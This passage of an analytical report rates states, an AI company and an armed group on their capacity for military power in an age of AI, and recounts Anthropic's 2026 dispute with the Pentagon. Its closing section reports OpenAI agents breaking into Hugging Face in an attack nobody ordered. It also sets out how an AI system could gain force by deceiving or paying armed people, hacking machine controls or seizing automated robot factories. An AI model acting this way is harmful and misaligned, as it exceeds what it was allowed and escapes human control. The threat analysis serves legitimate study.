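AI might also help people who have no army to kill large numbers of civilians. Kempkey and colleagues ask whether wars other than those between great powers would make catastrophic terrorism more harmful as AI advances. They express the expected harm as:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often groups try such attacks, the success rate is the share that succeed, and severity is the harm each successful attack does. If, to use invented numbers, groups make ten attempts a year, one in ten succeeds and each success kills 20 people, the expected toll is 20 deaths a year. Doubling both the attempt rate and the success rate would raise this to 80. Multiplying severity alone by a hundred would instead raise it to 2,000, so AI's effect on expected deaths depends heavily on which of the three factors it changes.

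Kempkey and colleagues rated how likely each factor is to rise as AI advances, not how much it would rise.

| How capabilities could spread or improve | Attempt rate | Success rate | Severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and equipment from war zones | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI help with planning | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
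| AI help with coordination between groups | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Low |

They rate an increase in severity as unlikely in all three rows for the near term. A model can explain and plan, but a group still has to obtain materials, build something that works and use it without being caught. Information about weapons has been freely available for decades without causing a surge in sophisticated attacks. Plotters used AI in several attacks and foiled plots in 2025, but there is little evidence that it improved their results.

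Mexican cartels show how quickly the number of attacks can grow when the equipment is cheap. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count that rose from 5 cartel drone attacks in 2020 to 233 in 2022, with another 260 in just the first six months of 2023. Some members of the cartels later reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly FPV drones, but most of this growth came earlier. The cartels were spreading human skill and commercial equipment, not advanced AI. Their attacks became far more frequent without becoming catastrophic, which fits the distinction between the number of attempts and their severity.

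The limit on severity could weaken. In laboratories, AI agents have already designed experiments and run them on robotic equipment. Biology is the area of greatest concern. A RAND study in January 2024 found that language models gave no significant help in planning biological attacks, but a RAND paper in December 2025 concluded that newer models could guide users through technical work. The two used different methods, so they don't measure a trend, but better models probably explain part of the difference. A nuclear attack remains much harder to carry out. Kempkey and colleagues cite the US National Academies' finding that terrorists would need a state's help, a failure of its controls or its collapse.

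One weakness of the formula is that it treats the three factors as independent. A more ambitious plan is usually more likely to fail, so success can become less likely as severity increases. Many groups also avoid indiscriminate killing because they need local people for recruits, money and shelter.

Even a successful attack may not give a group much military power. To deter an invasion, the group would have to make a believable threat and show that it would hold back if the enemy stayed away. Mass killing more often provokes an invasion than deters one. The attacks of September 2001 led the United States to invade Afghanistan, and Hamas's attack of October 2023 led Israel to invade Gaza. A stronger power may withdraw, however, when it has little at stake. American troops left Lebanon a few months after a 1983 bombing in Beirut killed 241 American service members. A mass-casualty weapon might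 therefore meet the denial test in a minor intervention, but in most cases its owner could do terrible harm and still have no reliable way to prevent defeat.

### Taking and holding territory

Taking and holding territory requires forces that can stay on it. On 4 September 2026 the Houthis attacked along Yemen's western coast, and within about a week they held the port of Mocha and key positions around the Bab el-Mandeb. *The Seven-Day Lightning Offensive That Changed Yemen's War* (Al-Qadhi, 2026) compares this with 2017, when forces backed by Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates took about 16 days to reach Mocha from the other direction. *Houthis advance along Yemeni coast, threaten Saudi oil exports* (Alashray, Brunnstrom and Choukeir, 2026) reports that the Houthis then continued towards strategic islands.

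Imported technology helped the Houthis, who in August had fired ballistic missiles and drones at the headquarters of the force defending the coast. But they had also spent nearly two years recruiting, and the defending force estimated that they had mobilised more than 76,000 fighters. That force had reason to exaggerate the figure when explaining its defeat, but even half as many would be a large army for a poor country.

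Their opponents also gave up much of the ground. The defenders withdrew at dawn on 10 September, and Al-Qadhi's sources said they had decided to pull out and had not simply collapsed under attack. Saudi Arabia asked for American military help, but the United States refused to intervene directly, according to Ynet's *US-Houthi talks focus on Red Sea shipping and Bab el-Mandeb* (2026). Turkey and Pakistan, which had signed a defence pact with Saudi Arabia the month before, had done no more than condemn the attacks on it. The offensive is good evidence that a group with little industry can defeat a local rival, but not that it could have defeated a well-supplied army that stayed to fight.

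Syria is a similar case. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that overthrew the Syrian government in December 2024, reportedly received about 150 FPV drones and 20 experienced operators from Ukraine. Kempkey and colleagues note that this aid seems to have helped only modestly and that the group had been making its own drones since 2019. Its fighters still had to advance on Damascus and occupy it.

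Of the ways to gain military power without a large industrial base, only buying or borrowing weapons directly equips an army to take and hold territory. This works best for an AI holder that already has soldiers and faces a weak or isolated enemy. Cyberattacks can help such an army advance, but on their own they mainly disrupt or destroy. Nuclear weapons are better at deterring conquest than achieving it, and mass-casualty attacks can do enormous harm but don't give the attacker control of anything. An AI holder with few people could try to occupy territory with ground robots instead of infantry, but it would then need a factory or a supplier to keep replacing them.

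## Which AI holders qualify, and under which test

To count the AI holders with decisive military power, we compare them on each industrial filter and then apply the three tests. The comparison covers 15 states, with Saudi Arabia representing the Gulf states, and the European members of NATO acting together. It also includes Anthropic as the example of an AI company and the Houthis as the example of an armed group. The ratings and counts are our own judgement.

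### Defence budgets and factories

The United States spent $954 billion on its military in 2025, 2.8 times China's estimated $336 billion, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026). But China manufactures at least 2.5 times as much as the United States, by the Defense Science Board's estimates. Robot installations suggest that Japan, South Korea and Germany come next, far behind.

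Military spending alone is a poor guide to military power. Ukraine spent $84.1 billion in 2025 and Saudi Arabia spent $83.2 billion. Ukraine has held off Russia for more than four years, while Saudi Arabia could not stop the Houthis from taking Yemen's western coast. Iran officially spent $7.4 billion, less than a tenth of the Saudi figure, and still kept most ships out of the Strait of Hormuz. Its true spending is higher because, according to SIPRI, oil revenue outside the official budget pays for part of its drone and missile programmes.

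### How the holders compare

Each holder gets a rating of high, medium or low on five filters:

- **Parts:** High means it could make every major part of a small drone at home. Medium means it makes several but lacks at least one essential part, such as magnets or battery cells. Low means it imports most of them.
- **Munitions:** High means it makes both shells and long-range missiles in large numbers. Medium means it makes one of these in quantity, or both on a smaller scale. Low means it imports most of its munitions or their main components.
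- **Electricity:** High means a large supply that runs mainly on domestic fuel or nuclear power. Medium means enough for arms factories, but with heavy fuel imports or a grid that enemies can easily hit. Low means chronic shortages or no grid of its own.
- **Integration:** High means its forces have used AI on a large scale in a recent war. Medium means they are buying or testing it. Low means there is little public sign of it, or the holder has no forces.
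- **AI access:** High means it has developers within a few months of the best and enough computers to run many copies. Medium means it relies on foreign models or chips. Low means it can get few advanced chips.

The rule for AI access borrows from *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), which measures a country's independence by the share of its AI computing power and leading models that comes from its own sources. The paper compares AI to combat aircraft, because a country that buys jets it can't build always depends on a foreign partner. The comparison is too pessimistic for open-weight models, which a developer can't take back once someone has downloaded them. It fits chips better, because a supplier can refuse to sell more.

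| Holder | Defence spending, 2025 ($bn) | Parts | Munitions | Electricity | Integration | AI access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 954 | Medium | High | High | High | High |
| China | 336 | High | High | High | Medium | High |
| Russia | 190 | Medium | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Ukraine | 84 | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Germany | 114 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
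| France | 68 | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| United Kingdom | 89 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| European NATO members together | 559 | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Japan | 62 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| South Korea | 48 | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| India | 92 | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Turkey | 30 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
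| Israel | 48 | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Iran | 7 (official budget) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| North Korea | No figure | Low | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Saudi Arabia | 83 | Low | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Anthropic | None | Low | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Houthis | No figure | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |

China is the only AI holder that can make every major drone part, so the parts column barely distinguishes between the other states. The munitions column does so more clearly. The integration ratings are the least certain because armed forces reveal little about how well they use AI, and the ratings for Japan, South Korea and India are based on especially little evidence.

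Europe's medium rating for AI is based on *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which found that European AI companies were 6 to 12 months behind the leaders and that Europe hosted about 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

### Three holders pass the great-power test

The baseline assumes that each holder fights with its own forces and that suppliers outside the war keep selling to it. To pass the great-power test, a holder needs a high rating for munitions, no low ratings and a defence budget of at least $168 billion, half of China's. The test uses China's budget because China spends less than the United States, the other possible opponent.

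The United States, China and Russia pass. The spending threshold is arbitrary, but the result does not depend much on it. Germany, the next largest spender, raised its budget by 24% in 2025. If German and Chinese spending kept growing at their 2025 rates, Germany would reach half of China's level in about three years, but it would still need to produce far more munitions.

The United States passes this test of endurance, but less securely than its budget suggests. It has the money, allies and civilian industry to rebuild over several years, and its nuclear weapons would make an attack on its homeland extremely dangerous. But in a war with China, it would be fighting the country that makes most of the world's magnets, with its missile stocks already depleted.

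Russia has the weakest claim of the three. It makes huge numbers of shells and has kept a large war going since 2022. According to SIPRI, it is buying cheaper weapons in large numbers, partly to make up for lost aircraft and armoured vehicles, and paying more for parts because sanctions force it to use new suppliers. China is the most important of these suppliers. Russia could probably sustain a long war against the United States with Chinese parts, but not without them.

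Expert writing on the AI race usually focuses on an even smaller group. Kreps and colleagues describe a race between leading AI powers, "particularly the United States and China". Negele and colleagues place Europe behind both because it lacks America's military strength and China's industrial scale. Clancy and Naugle allow for a wider contest that includes regional powers and alliances. These descriptions of the competition are not forecasts of how many countries could sustain a great-power war.

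### Six pass the regional test

A holder passes the regional test if it could defeat at least one rival or neighbour that has no nuclear weapons. The United States, China, Russia, Turkey, Israel and the Houthis pass.

These six victories would be very different achievements. China spends 18 times as much as Taiwan, but it might still lose if the United States intervened. Russia has failed to defeat Ukraine and passes only because it could beat a smaller neighbour, as it beat Georgia in 2008. Turkey has already helped change the course of a war in Libya, and a fund for its own arms industry now accounts for 22% of its military spending. The Houthis pass because they beat a local force that withdrew, which is weak evidence of how they would do against a stronger one.

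India and South Korea fail because their rivals have nuclear weapons, not because their industry is weak. India spends nearly eight times as much as Pakistan, but it could not safely push for complete victory. Pakistan also ordered Chinese aircraft and missiles after fighting India in May 2025, so it can draw on a great power's factories. If a limited victory were enough, India and South Korea would both pass, and eight holders would qualify.

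### Fifteen pass the denial test

Only Saudi Arabia and Anthropic fail the denial test. Eight of the 15 that pass have nuclear weapons: the United States, China, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, India, North Korea and, most analysts believe, Israel. These eight could therefore deter conquest without advanced AI or large drone factories.

The other seven are Ukraine, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Turkey, Iran and the Houthis. Ukraine is the best-tested case, but its defense has been very expensive. It spent 40% of its national income on its armed forces in 2025 and received $52.2 billion from partners to support its state budget. Japan would be hard to invade but more vulnerable to a blockade, since it imports much of its fuel. The Houthis pass only when the stronger power has little at stake.

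Changing the test therefore raises the number of qualifying holders from three to 15, even though their industry and AI stay the same. The true numbers for the regional and denial tests are higher, because many countries are missing from the table. Azerbaijan has already won a regional war, and Poland, which spends 4.5% of its national income on defence, would probably pass the denial test.

### Changing three assumptions

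The counts below cover the 17 single holders, except that the third row treats Europe as one actor.

| Assumption | Great-power test | Regional test | Denial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| China stops selling parts abroad | 2: Russia leaves | 6: no change | 14: Ukraine leaves |
| European NATO members pool production and fight as one | 4: Europe enters | 6: no change | 13: Europe replaces Germany, France and the United Kingdom |
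| Robot factories double output every year, starting in the United States and China | 2: Russia leaves | 6: Saudi Arabia enters, the Houthis leave | 15: Saudi Arabia enters, the Houthis leave |

A Chinese cut-off of parts would not change the regional count, because regional wars are often short enough to fight from stockpiles. Ukraine is a harder case. A general cut-off would hurt Russia's drone production too, but if both sides ran short of drones, artillery would matter more, and Russia makes far more shells. Ukraine would probably leave the group once its stocks of parts ran out, unless Europe could supply both motors and shells.

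**Pooling by allies.** European NATO members together spend 1.7 times as much as China and almost three times as much as Russia, although their money buys less because European wages and prices are higher. These countries can also make shells in large numbers. But 29 governments control the money, and Negele and colleagues describe their AI policies as fragmented. An alliance counts as a single power only if its members share weapons when all of them are short. The United States recently did the opposite by moving its own THAAD deliveries ahead of its customers'.

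Europe might also pool production with the United States instead of becoming a separate power. NATO accounts for 55% of world military spending. If its members acted as one, there would be three great powers: NATO, China and Russia. If China and Russia also acted as one, there would be two.

**Robot factories.** If every country's robot output doubles each year, their relative positions stay the same. If arms production starts in proportion to 2025 defence spending and then grows in line with robot output, Germany would need a head start of about 7 months over China to reach half of China's level, India about 10 months and Japan about 17. They are unlikely to get one, since China already installs far more robots than anyone else. Russia would probably start later than the two leaders. A two-year delay would cut its production relative to theirs to a quarter of what it would otherwise be,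 well below the threshold.

The changes for Saudi Arabia and the Houthis are more speculative. Saudi Arabia has money and energy but has struggled to turn them into effective ground forces. Ground robots might solve that problem if another country sold the Saudis large numbers of them. The Houthis would lose much of their ability to impose costs on their enemies if those enemies could make interceptors as cheaply as the Houthis get drones.

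A long enough lead in robot factories could leave only one great power, especially if China started first, since it already leads in manufacturing.

### What happened when Anthropic said no

An AI company with the best model in the world could still fail all three tests, because it owns no weapons factories or army. But it could matter if it were able to withhold its model from a state that has them. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 is the best evidence so far of how much power this gives a company.

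American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met the company on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers. He threatened that if Anthropic did not give way by 27 February, he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

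After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Anthropic's model, Claude, was still in the Pentagon's systems when the war with Iran began the next day, so the company's refusal had not deprived the military of it by then.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that once the Pentagon had installed a Claude model, Anthropic could not access, change or shut it down. The company could not see what users asked, and its two restrictions existed only in the contract. If a state loses its AI supplier but already runs the model on computers it controls, it can keep using that model and falls behind only as newer ones appear. Losing a supplier of drone motors has a faster effect, because the state runs out of motors within months.

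A company can also train a model to refuse certain tasks. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. The Pentagon used a version with fewer restrictions and tested each new model before approving it, so it had a good chance of finding such refusals.

### How quickly the Pentagon found replacements

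Replacing Claude took longer than the six months Trump had allowed. On 10 September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models, and that the Maven work had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake. In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement was complete and had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had reason to make the change sound easy, and there is no public test of how well the new models do the same work.

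The Pentagon could switch because several companies had similar models. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes two of them joining Google's model on the Pentagon's general AI platform in August. The military's own systems may have held users back more than the change of supplier did. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could accomplish as much as four hours on government systems, because the official platform did not allow users to build AI agents.

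Anthropic says the designation that followed its refusal has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The courts have given it some protection. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company, and struck down one designation along with the wider bans. The following month an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

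The dispute is weaker evidence about a company whose model nobody else can match. In April, while the government was calling Anthropic a security risk, it was discussing how to use Mythos, the company's new model for cybersecurity. The National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it. A unique model would give a company more bargaining power, but it would also give the state more reason to force the company to hand it over, as Hegseth had threatened to do.

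### How a company or an AI system could gain force

A company that wanted military force of its own would have three main ways to get it:

- It could work through a state, which would provide weapons and soldiers in return for AI. The company would have influence, but the state would still command the force.
- It could buy weapons or factories, but it would need governments to license the sales and let it keep what it bought.
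- It could gain control of other people's factories through the AI that runs them. This would be easiest if the factories used models on the company's own computers, which it could switch off or alter. Owners could protect themselves by running their own copies, as the Pentagon did.

Companies still matter to governments as partners. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and AI companies that would set standards for distinguishing military from civilian AI. They expect companies to join partly because governments would pay more for approved systems and shut unapproved ones out of valuable markets. Both incentives give states power over the companies.

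An AI system acting for its own purposes would start from an even weaker position than a company. It can't legally own a factory, and it needs a data centre that other people own, power and guard. Clancy and Naugle note that Iran has already attacked some data centres with drones. The system would have to persuade, deceive or pay armed people, or break into the computers that control machines. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July showed that AI systems can organise an attack nobody ordered, but those agents didn't take over any factories or weapons.

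No AI system passes any of the three tests on its own today. More automation could change that, because a fully automated factory might have no workers to notice strange orders and refuse them. An AI system that took control of robot factories and the weapons they made would no longer need a state to supply it, but it would still have to defend those factories against surrounding states.
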